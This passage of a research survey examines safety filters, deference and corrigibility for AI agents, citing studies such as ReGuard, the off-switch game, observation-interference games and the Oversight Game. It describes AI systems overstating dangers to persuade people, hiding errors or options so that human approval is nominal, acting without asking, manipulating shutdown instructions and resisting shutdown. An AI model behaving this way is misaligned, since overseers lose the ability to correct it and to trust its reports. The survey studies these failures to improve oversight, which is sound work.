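| 1 | 0 | 2 | Blocks it and pauses |

When the reviewer has two units left, the agent can safely send a trivial request. If an urgent change arrives next, the reviewer uses the last unit to check it, and the agent can pause before another one comes. With one unit left, the same request would leave the reviewer unable to check an urgent change, which could arrive immediately. The filter must therefore block the request, even if it is only about renaming a button. A judge who read the request by itself would find nothing wrong with it, and an agent that weighed average harm might also send it if urgent changes were rare.

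The result depends heavily on the assumptions about the reviewer. If a trivial request could sometimes use two units, the filter would also have to block it at two units. If the reviewer might spend every pause answering other people's messages, and so recover nothing, no policy would be safe, because three urgent changes would exhaust the reviewer and the fourth would go unchecked whatever the agent did.

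### Tests on language models

*From Refusal to Recovery* describes ReGuard, a filter made by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with reinforcement learning in simulators. In the main test, ReGuard read a text description of a road and steered a car moving at constant speed past two obstacles. It succeeded in 77.3 per cent of runs. The best of five models not trained for the task, GPT-5 set to reason as little as possible, succeeded in 39.5 per cent. A controller that knew the car's exact position and direction succeeded in 85.2 per cent.

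These models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer from the comparison how well a current model would do without special training. In a more useful comparison, the developers trained the same small model to choose actions that a second language model judged safe, and it succeeded in only 44.4 per cent of runs. Learning from what happened to the car therefore worked much better than learning from another model's judgements.

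The monitor and the fallback also have to suit each other. One alternative fallback succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs when it was in control throughout. But it helped little when the developers paired it with a monitor trained to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step, because that monitor often triggered too late for the fallback to steer away.

A serious weakness of ReGuard is that its monitor recognised only 56 per cent of the actions that led to situations from which its fallback could not recover. This is its true-negative rate, since "positive" here means safe. GPT-5's rate was 92 per cent, but only because it called nearly everything unsafe, including 98 per cent of the safe actions. ReGuard is useful as a driver, but its monitor doesn't meet the theorem's accuracy condition, and its developers don't claim a formal guarantee.

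The shopping test was much smaller. ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within budget, while the small model without this training kept five within budget. In the cart described above, ReGuard removed the $14.47 item first. That left only one affordable order, which ReGuard found. GPT-4o removed the four most expensive items first, which is a simpler and safer approach.

Other developers prompt a language model to predict consequences instead of training a filter on outcomes. *SafePred* (2026) describes such a system for agents that use computers. In one of its examples, an agent clears out old logs, which may do no immediate damage but makes later audits impossible.

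Prediction of this kind doesn't always help. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four models with and without it. When the system blocked actions it predicted would break a rule, all four followed the rules better in digital office tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points on a 100-point scale. But three of the four completed fewer simulated household tasks with confirmed safety. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks. Showing the agent the predictions without blocking actions made two of the four models worse at following the office rules.

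Zhao and colleagues also found that predictions of risk became less reliable further into the future, where a safe set depends on them most. Some of the safety gains remained even when they corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content.

### Advice to a simulated driver

ReGuard's developers also tested it as an adviser. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played a human driver, and ReGuard could influence the car only by talking to this driver. ReGuard spoke when its monitor flagged the driver's intended action as dangerous.

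| Simulated driver | Success without advice | Success with advice | Share of steps with advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent messages | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

The developers had told the second driver to do the opposite of any advice that didn't sound very urgent. ReGuard learned to tell the ordinary driver that turning left would lead towards the goal, but to warn the second driver about the obstacles and put the direction to turn in capital letters.

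The developers included the correct action in ReGuard's instructions and its task was to persuade the driver to take it, so these gains don't measure how well ReGuard can decide what a driver should do. In a separate test with advice at every step, safety training helped more when the driver was harder to persuade. The original small model, also told the correct action, got the ordinary driver to the goal in 82.4 per cent of runs, and ReGuard did so in 84.9 per cent. With the driver who heeded only urgent messages, the figures were 42.9 and 53.3 per cent.

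Advising the ordinary driver at every step also worked much better than advising only when the monitor raised an alarm, which gave 64.2 per cent. Missed dangers and the driver's poor choices between warnings may each explain part of this difference, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### A racing study with real drivers

A language model that plays a driver may react quite differently from a person. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. These filters corrected the person's actions instead of an AI's, adjusting the driver's steering, acceleration and braking to keep the car on the track and away from an opponent.

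The study compared two filters that used the same learned safety value. A last-resort filter left the driver alone until the car reached the edge of the safe set, then took over completely. The researchers' new filter made smaller corrections earlier. At each step it chose the controls $u$ closest to the driver's own that satisfied

$$Q(x, u) \geq \gamma V(x)$$

where $V(x)$ is the safety value in the car's present state $x$, $Q(x,u)$ is the value if the car uses controls $u$, and $\gamma$ was 0.7. If the present value is 10, the driver can do anything that keeps it at 7 or above. The limit tightens as the car approaches the edge of the safe set.

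Everyone first drove for five minutes without help. For the next ten minutes, 29 people had the new filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had none. All of them knew only that they might receive AI assistance. Everyone then drove for another five minutes without help.

Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, and left the track significantly less often than drivers without help. They also had fewer collisions, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The new filter and the last-resort filter didn't differ significantly in safety. The new filter intervened more often (30.3 per cent of the time against 19.7 per cent), but its average correction was smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale).

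People with the new filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the last-resort filter. They reported slightly less control than people without any filter, but the difference wasn't significant. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest loss. Self-reports also don't establish how much control people actually had.

Drivers may have come to rely too much on the filters. Both groups with filters drove slower laps once the help ended, while the unassisted group kept improving. These differences weren't statistically significant either, but Oh and colleagues list over-reliance as a possible drawback of their filter.

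The results don't justify correcting a code reviewer's verdicts in the same way, because if the AI can adjust the reviewer's rejections, the reviewer is no longer overseeing it. But they do suggest how a filter might change an agent's requests. When the reviewer's attention begins to fall, the filter could combine several small questions into one, instead of allowing them all and then suddenly blocking everything.

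### When the filter persuades

A filter that gives advice can itself influence people in the way that oversight needs protection from. ReGuard's instructions were to "convince the human," and they included a note that one driver would listen only if the message sounded urgent. An urgent warning seems justified if the obstacle is real and the advice is right. But the safety value depends only on whether the car crashes, so an exaggerated warning would score as highly as an accurate one if both made the driver turn.

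A coding agent's filter could have the same problem. Suppose the filter counts leaving a security flaw live as failure, and the reviewer hesitates to approve the repair. The filter might then favour whatever message gets the repair approved, even one that overstates the danger. If the agent's diagnosis is wrong, the filter would favour messages that persuade the reviewer to approve a bad change.

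Repeated warnings would probably also become less effective. The simulated driver followed a fixed instruction, so the hundredth urgent message worked as well as the first. A real driver who received urgent advice at 72 per cent of steps would soon learn to ignore it, and a reviewer might do the same.

One remedy is to restrict the fallback to actions that don't rely on persuasion. In the attention example, the agent pauses. A coding agent could also restore an earlier version of the code or send a standard report with every test result. Another remedy is to include harm to the reviewer's judgement in the failure set, for instance by counting a false belief about a serious risk as a failure. The filter would then need information about the reviewer's beliefs, which are much harder to observe than a car crash.

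In an emergency, a fallback restricted to a fixed report may not get the reviewer's attention in time. A team could allow urgent messages for a short list of dangers that the filter can verify, such as card numbers appearing on a public page, and count how often those warnings turn out to be true.

### Whether the same model could serve manipulation

Bajcsy and Fisac warn that developers with a good model of how people respond could use it to manipulate them. However, a safety filter needs only the set of plausible responses, not a prediction of which is most likely. It treats them all alike, which they argue makes its predictions harder to use for manipulation. They add that a secure filter, which nobody can remove or alter without authority, would help to detect misuse.

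This reply has some merit. A manipulator who wants to raise a reviewer's chance of approval from 50 to 73 per cent needs to know how each message changes that chance. If the set of possible responses contains both approval and rejection whatever the agent writes, it doesn't help the manipulator.

But a useful filter has to account for how the AI's actions change the person's responses. The advice to use a microwave-safe bowl protects the child because it removes a dangerous response from the plausible set. The same kind of model could also be used to predict that a plain description leaves both approval and rejection possible, while an alarming one leaves only approval. The manipulator could then choose the alarming description without knowing any probabilities.

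Bajcsy later helped to build a robot that uses predictions similarly. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) simulated a person and a robot reaching for objects on the same table. The robot predicted a range of human movements for each of its own plans, and could reach for an object first if it expected the person to choose another. They aimed to make the robot "maximally influential" whenever it still had a safe way out.

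Over 1,000 trials, this robot finished in 1.9 seconds on average, while a robot that prepared for the person's worst possible movement, regardless of its own plan, took 2.6 seconds. The faster robot's collision rate was slightly higher, at 1.9 per cent compared with 1.4 per cent. Pandya and colleagues had good reasons to want a more efficient robot, and their simulated person lost little by taking a different mug. But the experiment shows that a robot can plan against a set of responses and still deliberately influence the person.

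Designers can also add a target set, the states that the AI should reach while avoiding failure. In ReGuard, the target was the far end of the road. If a developer made the reviewer's approval the target instead, the AI would look for messages that win approval from every plausible version of the reviewer. Such messages would be harder to find than ones that usually work, but more reliable.

Worst-case sets therefore offer only limited protection, and they protect least when designers narrow them to make the filter less cautious. A secure filter would stop outsiders from changing the target, but it wouldn't restrain a company that chose the target itself. Someone who wants to manipulate people can already train an AI on those people's approval, without a safety filter. The added risk from the filter comes mainly from better models of how people respond, so developers should restrict access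 to those models even if they publish the method.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The theorem guarantees that the filter keeps the AI out of situations that the AI recognises as failures. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish these from the real failure set, which consists of states of the world and the person that violate a critical need. For example, a chatbot might make a racist remark without detecting the harm to the user, so the filter could work as designed and still fail to protect them.

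*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how serious this problem can be. In one experiment, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter trained and run with an ordinary camera, which couldn't show the temperature reliably, failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also had an infrared camera succeeded every time.

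A reviewer's attention is similarly hard to observe, since the agent can't tell from a quick approval whether the reviewer read the change. If the agent estimates that two units of attention remain when there is only one, the filter will allow a request it should block. Kim and colleagues found that extra sensors during training could make a robot safer even if it later had only an ordinary camera, though the robot also became more cautious. Developers might use eye tracking to train a filter in the same way, then have it estimate attention from ordinary review data, but nobody knows yet how well this would work.

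People also have to specify what counts as failure. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources: rules set by society and designers, common sense learned from data, a user's explicit feedback, and needs the AI infers from the user's behaviour. Explicit rules are easier to inspect, but they can omit needs that nobody thought to write down. ReGuard learns a single fixed specification, so its developers would have to retrain it if the rules changed. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a robot filter that accepts a new constraint while running, given as an image of what to avoid. A software team would need similar flexibility to forbid even short outages before a holiday sale.

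A filter that guards against hidden dangers will also block some safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared filters that missed hazards at the same rate but represented the situation differently. A filter whose representation came from safety labels alone refused about half as many safe actions as filters with more general representations. General representations often grouped safe and dangerous situations together, so the filter had to refuse both. This suggests that the internal state a coding agent uses for its ordinary work may be a poor basis for judging when to leave a reviewer alone.

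The guarantee also no longer holds when a person does something outside the predicted set. For example, the agent may assume that a busy reviewer will leave a change waiting, but the reviewer instead passes it to a colleague who approves it unread. Training in simulation doesn't solve this, because the simulator needs its own model of the reviewer, and Ye and colleagues found that simulated people tend to be too much alike.

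Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned filters to provide only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and these can sound stronger than they are. A filter with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of missing a disaster on each change has about a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one over 1,000 changes.

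## When an AI should ask, defer or accept being stopped

A safety filter intervenes only when an action could make failure unavoidable. Most of a coding agent's decisions have lower stakes. A change might help the shop or hurt it, and the reviewer may be better able to judge which. The agent can act on its own judgement or defer, which means leaving the decision to the reviewer by asking first or accepting correction.

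### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses the simplest version of this choice. An AI is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. It aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows $U$. The AI can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

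Suppose the agent thinks a change has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the shop and a 40 per cent chance of costing it 10. Acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. Waiting for a reviewer who always judges correctly is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, because the reviewer blocks every harmful change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the AI thinks the action could either help or harm.

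The gain comes from the information in the reviewer's decision. If lightning, say, switched the agent off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the agent would do better to act. A fallible reviewer falls between these cases. If the reviewer misjudges a change with probability $e$, whether it is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

This drops below 2 once $e$ exceeds 0.4, and from then on the agent does better to act alone.

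More generally, if the stakes are equal on both sides and the change is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, waiting beats acting only when $e < 1-p$. The agent should therefore wait only if the reviewer is less likely to be wrong than it is. An agent that is 99 per cent confident should wait only for a reviewer who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. An agent that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a perfect reviewer and loses by waiting for any other. A larger loss from a bad change favours waiting. If that loss were 100 instead of 10, the agent that is 99 per cent confident should wait for any reviewer who errs less than about 9 per cent of the time.

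Sometimes acting alone is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But both $p$ and $e$ are the agent's own estimates. An agent that is 99 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time will act alone and earn 2 on average, whereas deferring to a reviewer with a 10 per cent error rate would earn it 5. The agent can also affect $e$. If its constant requests tire the reviewer, the reviewer makes more mistakes, and the same calculation then gives the agent more reason to act without asking.

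Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't use a fixed error rate. Their fallible person is a Boltzmann chooser, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the AI's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the AI's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi^{H}}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\, P(\text{correction})$$

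Here $\pi^{H}(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, and a correction is a decision that overrules the AI's best guess. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty and with how closely the person's permission depends on the action's value. The second term is the loss the AI would expect if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any kind of human irrationality, and shows that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics.

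In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the AI's incentive to wait, but the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

The model also assumes that asking causes no loss and that the person is the AI's only source of information about $U$. With a 10 per cent error rate, asking is worthwhile in the example only if it causes a loss of less than 3. An AI with another way to learn about $U$ might avoid the reviewer for a while. It could put the change live, watch the orders for an hour and then decide whether to keep it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which matters for oversight because the shop bears the risk during that hour.

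### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the AI knows, which is usually not true of a reviewer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the AI and the person different information. They find that the AI may then have a reason to avoid oversight, even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

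In the paper's main example, an agent has code that would delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table gives the value of running it.

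| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the person can't tell which code it has. Running the code has an average value of -1 on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The overall average is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

The best joint plan is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and to wait only when the code is modern. The person can now infer from the agent's waiting that the code is modern. The person again agrees only on version 2.0, and the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. But the plan works by having the agent make half of the decisions without the person, including one that turns out badly.

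If the agent could tell the person which code it has, it could always wait, and the person would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI can always defer without loss if it can tell the person everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to what the person already knows. Conversely, it never needs to defer to a person whose observations add nothing to its own.

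Giving a person more information doesn't always make an AI defer to them more. In one example with three versions of an operating system, the AI always waits for the person when they see only the first digit of the version number. When they see the full number, the AI's best plan is to run one kind of code without asking. The full number helps the person judge the other kind of code, but only if they know which kind it is, and the AI's waiting now tells them. Giving the AI more messages to send can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a single extra message takes the AI from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

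Garber and colleagues prove that such cases can exist, but leave open how often they arise in practice. Their proofs assume a single decision, questions that carry no penalty, and a payoff shared by the person and the AI. That payoff may not capture everything the person cares about, such as keeping control over their own files, so they may not want the plan that maximises it. For a code reviewer, adding a short "approve?" button may be worse than changing nothing if the agent can't also explain what it knows.

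### Why a helpful AI might hide things

An AI can leave the final decision with the person and still control it by limiting what the person sees. An AI that seeks approval has an obvious reason to report selectively. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) asks whether an AI that shares the person's goals would ever do the same. In an assistance game, the AI and the person receive the same reward, but only the person knows how it depends on what happens. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person strictly more information.

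Sharing a person's goals removes an agent's incentive to hide errors. Suppose an agent tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips, and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and -2 if it failed. Without an error log, running the experiment is worth -0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average. An agent that shares the person's goals therefore turns logging on, whereas Lang and colleagues' agent, which was trained on the person's approval, learned to hide errors.

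Emmons and colleagues still find three reasons for a helpful AI to hide information. One is that hiding some information can convey other information. For example, a person might ask for a list of available CUDA versions when only the AI knows which ones work with the machine's other software. If the AI can't tell the person which ones work, its best option is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. This incentive disappears if the AI has no private information or can freely tell the person everything it knows.

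Whether the shortened list is less informative depends on what the person knows about the agent. Someone who knows the agent's rule learns which versions are compatible, which the full list wouldn't have told them. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint plan in which the AI's policy as a whole withholds nothing in this sense from a person who understands it. The missing versions seem not to exist to someone who doesn't know the rule.

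An AI may also hide information to find out what the person wants. In another example, a person must choose between two computers for a job. Both have ordinary processors, but the AI will later have to choose for the person between an ordinary machine and one with graphics chips. If the AI mislabels one of the computers as a graphics machine, it can learn from the person's choice which kind they prefer. The person could instead reveal the preference through an agreed code, such as picking the first computer to mean "graphics", but people rarely choose that way. If asking and answering questions took no time or effort, the AI would have no incentive to hide the information. Emmons and colleagues caution that in practice questions take time, and that people and AI systems may misunderstand each other.

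The remaining reason is that the person makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is better than the other, by either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page gives the better setting and the size of the difference, while a short summary gives only the better setting. For a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta = 1$, the summary is worth about 3.93 and the manual about 3.86. The summary is worth more because it leaves out the size of the difference, and the chooser errs more often after learning that the difference is only 1. A perfectly rational person would get 4 either way, so this incentive to withhold information disappears when the person chooses optimally.

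The difference here is tiny and depends on a particular model of human error. But the same logic can justify hiding much more. In a simulation, Emmons and colleagues had a person choose among five products, each with one feature visible to the person and another that the AI could sometimes see. The AI could hide products from view. When the AI had no private information, hiding more products made the result worse. The more private information it had, the more products it could usefully hide, up to a point. When the person chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding every product but one, even though it knew less about the products than the person did.

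A reviewer who sees only one option and clicks "approve" seems to be in control, and the log will record a human decision. An agent that considers its reviewer unreliable could therefore make the decision itself by presenting only one option, without bypassing the approval step. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they withhold something and let users override it. In code review, the agent could simply state that it has left out twelve test results and provide a button to show them.

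### A repeated game of asking and overseeing

The models so far either cover one decision or attach no penalty to questions. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a long series of decisions in which questions carry a penalty. A fixed, already trained policy proposes each action. The AI then chooses to *play* (act on the proposal) or *ask*, while the person simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*.

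| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The person's oversight process keeps it, replaces it or shuts the system down |

The top right cell is unusual for a model of oversight because if the AI plays, the person can't stop it, however closely they are watching. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical and to isolate what would make an AI defer by choice. A code reviewer who can block a release or cut off the agent's access has more power than the person in this game.

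Their main theorem gives conditions under which the AI's pursuit of autonomy doesn't harm the person. It requires the interaction to be a potential game, which means that a single function $\Phi$ tracks both parties' incentives. Whenever one party changes its policy and the other doesn't, the change in its own expected total reward equals the change in $\Phi$. The two parties' values then have the form

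$$V^{AI} = \Phi(\pi^{AI}, \pi^{H}) + U^{AI}(\pi^{H}) \qquad V^{H} = \Phi(\pi^{AI}, \pi^{H}) + U^{H}(\pi^{AI})$$

The extra term in each value depends only on what the other party does. The theorem also requires an "ask-burden" assumption, under which $U^{H}$ doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in some situation. This means the person gets no separate benefit from being asked.

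Now suppose the AI makes this switch in one situation while the person's policy stays the same.

1. The term $U^{AI}$ depends only on the person's policy, so it doesn't change. If the AI's value doesn't fall, then $\Phi$ doesn't fall.
2. By the ask-burden assumption, $U^{H}$ doesn't fall either.
3. The person's value is the sum of $\Phi$ and $U^{H}$, so it doesn't fall.

The proof is correct, but the result depends mostly on its assumptions. Suppose an agent gains 3 by skipping a question and the reviewer loses 5 as a result. In a potential game, $\Phi$ would have to rise by 3 and $U^{H}$ would have to fall by 8, but the ask-burden assumption rules out that fall. The theorem therefore covers only games whose assumptions already prevent the agent from benefiting at the reviewer's expense.

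Developers can satisfy both conditions by giving the AI and the person the same reward, but then the result is obvious, since whatever helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different rewards in which the only correction is a shutdown. This version requires the person to value the outcome of each proposed action at least as highly as the AI does, which excludes most of the conflicts that oversight is meant to catch. According to the summary on the conference page for *The Oversight Game*, the rewards were designed to make cooperation the natural outcome.

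A weaker guarantee holds when the AI's and the person's rewards differ slightly. If each party's reward includes a private component of at most $\kappa$ per step, a switch that benefits the AI leaves the person worse off by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 40, which would be a large loss in an environment where the penalty for the worst mistake is 50.

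### What the two players learned

That penalty comes from the first experiment, in which a simulated agent crossed a grid. The developers had trained its original policy before adding lava, so its usual route went through three patches of it. Entering lava carried a penalty of 50 for both players, while asking and overseeing carried penalties of 0.1 each. The simulated person could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a random safe move. These corrections were enough, provided the agent asked in the right places. During training, violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the two players settled on intervening 28.2 per cent of the time.

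The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles tools such as email, payments and smart locks. In one, a user asks the assistant to give guests access to a house without making clear who the guests are or how long they should have access. One language model, the assistant, learned when to ask, and a second, the overseer, learned when to step in. Both were tested on 30 scenarios that neither had trained on. Across ten training runs, the assistant asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. The overseer stepped in at 99.8 per cent of the risky steps and 2.7 per cent of the safe ones.

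The second language model played the human in this experiment. It had the same reward as the assistant and trained alongside it. Whenever one model asked and the other oversaw at a risky step, the environment guaranteed a safe result, so the overseer's error rate, in the terms of the off-switch game, was zero. The results show that two models can learn to coordinate under these rules, but they are not evidence of how a person would respond.

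According to the same conference summary, an AI that asks too often will stop getting useful answers. This problem partly motivated the game, but the game also leaves it out. In both experiments, each question carried a fixed penalty, and the hundredth correction worked as well as the first. A version for code review would need to let the overseer's accuracy fall as requests pile up, which would give the agent a reason to save its questions for important changes.

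### Taking back control when errors cluster

An overseer also has to decide how long to stay involved. An agent's mistakes may come in bursts. For example, an agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file and then be misled by the results. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models these bursts with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further ones.

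Suppose an agent normally makes 0.1 serious errors an hour, and each error adds 0.5 to that rate, an effect that halves every hour. Right after two errors in quick succession, the rate is 1.1 an hour. If review is worth the reviewer's time only while the rate is above 0.5, the reviewer should take over and, if nothing else goes wrong, hand control back after about 80 minutes. Fixing the two errors isn't enough reason to hand it back sooner, because the misunderstanding that caused them may still be in the agent's working notes.

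Records of real agents give this picture some support. Yan and colleagues labelled errors in 163 coding sessions and tested their predictions on 78 of them, which contained 52 incidents. Models that used the history of earlier incidents predicted later ones better than models that didn't. This also held in 950 runs from a benchmark of agents facing competing goals. The analyses were exploratory and the labels were provisional. A hard task could also produce a burst of errors without one causing the next, although the models accounted for some differences in context.

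Yan and colleagues then trained a policy in a simulation to choose between two modes of work. In one, a person directs the project with the AI's help and decides how much checking to do. In the other, the AI works alone. A penalty for switching discourages constant handovers. The learned policy scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. How much it used the person depended heavily on how strongly errors led to further errors. In runs that began with the AI in charge, the person was in control for 0.9 per cent of the time when this effect was half its normal strength, 46.4 per cent at normal strength and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times normal. Raising the fixed part of the cost of the person's time from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the person's share from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent.

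Unlike the person in the Oversight Game, this supervisor can take control without the AI's consent, but not instantly, because the policy sets only the rate at which handovers happen. At a rate of two an hour, the average wait is 30 minutes, with a 37 per cent chance of a longer one. Yan and colleagues say critical incidents may need a separate emergency override.

The model also assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. If a discount code fails unnoticed for two days, the estimated error rate doesn't rise during that time, so the policy would leave the agent in charge when the supervisor should intervene. It would leave an agent in charge longest if that agent had learned to hide its errors. The incident record therefore has to come from a source that the agent doesn't write, such as server alarms or customers' complaints.

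### Corrigibility and the conditions for control

An agent in the off-switch game accepts being stopped only while its own calculation favours waiting. Many safety researchers want something firmer, which they call corrigibility. In the definition that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015, a corrigible AI does four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its developers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
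- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make part of this definition precise for the case where a person can tell an AI to shut down. For the person to be in control, the AI must follow the instruction fully, and it must not inappropriately influence the decision to give it. An instruction that the AI has obtained by pressure or by keeping the person in the dark doesn't count as control. Carey and Everitt turn this into three conditions:

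- **Obedience:** the AI always shuts down when told to, even in situations where the person wouldn't normally give that instruction.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they can see, letting the AI continue would be worse on average than stopping it. The AI has to act so that this remains true.
- **Caution:** shutting the AI down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than some neutral level.

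A cautious AI doesn't keep itself running by becoming indispensable. Even if the agent converting the customer records is perfectly obedient, a sensible reviewer won't stop it halfway, because that would leave the shop unable to take orders. To be cautious, the agent would have to keep a working copy of the old records until the conversion is complete.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the person does no worse than the neutral level. A vigilant person says stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient AI then stops. The person therefore does at least as well as they would by stopping the AI every time, and caution ensures that stopping it every time is no worse than the neutral level.

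Vigilance is a low standard. The rational reviewer in Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model counts as vigilant, even though the agent chooses its tests to win approvals and the review is worth no more than rejecting everything. Carey and Everitt also note that an AI could meet all three conditions while manipulating people about matters other than shutdown, if it also did enough good. For example, it might cure cancer while talking its overseers into giving it more computing power.

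An AI could instead try to work out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call an AI shutdown aligned if it always stops when stopping is better for the person, whatever the person says. One of their examples is a chatbot that manipulates a user's instruction and then does the opposite, but understands the user well enough to stop at the right times anyway. This works until the user's values change. If the user comes to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot does worse than one that had shut down. They prove that the AI's obedience and the person's vigilance are exactly what is needed to protect the person through such changes, as long as the changes don't make the person less vigilant.

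No existing training method reliably produces all this. Utility indifference gives the AI a compensating reward for being shut down, so that it gains nothing by resisting, but the AI may still neglect the off switch or build other systems that can't be stopped. Causal indifference trains the AI as though it couldn't affect the instruction, much like the path-specific objectives described earlier. An AI trained this way prepares for shutdown but has no reason to keep the person informed. An AI that learns the person's goals, as in the off-switch game, may ignore instructions if it thinks the person is irrational or starts with mistaken beliefs about what they want.

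Carey and Everitt propose training the AI on its task with the three conditions as strict constraints. This produces a policy that meets them, if one exists. But developers can check vigilance and caution exactly only if they know what the person truly values, and if they knew that, they could simply have the AI pursue it. In practice they would have to approximate, for instance by favouring reversible actions or by having other AI systems debate a plan's merits.

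For a coding agent, some of the conditions are easier to check than to train. A team can stop the agent at random moments, including when no reviewer would have wanted to stop it, and check whether it stops and whether the shop still works. These drills test obedience and caution, but no test of the agent alone can establish vigilance, which depends as much on the reviewer as on the agent.

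## Keeping the overseer's judgement independent and testing it

Whether a reviewer stops the agent at the right moment depends on the reviewer's knowledge, attention and motives as well as on the off switch. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
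- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job.

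### How an agent's ordinary work weakens them

The reviewer loses causal power when the agent acts before asking, as it did when it converted the customer records. Rejection was still a real option, though an unattractive one. Sterz and colleagues distinguish unattractive options from pseudo-options, such as a reject button that does nothing.

A reviewer can't tell what they are approving when a request doesn't reveal its effects. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

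Self-control includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars who has so little to do that any normal person's mind would wander. Reviewing forty requests to rename buttons could have the same effect. A more reliable agent can make this worse, because it is reasonable to turn to other things when a system rarely fails.

A reviewer's intentions can conflict with careful oversight because the reviewer is often also the person who wants the work finished. Late on release day, that person has a reason not to find a fault. Accountability can also weaken oversight. If reviewers have to write a report every time they overrule the agent, they may let a bad change through to avoid writing one.

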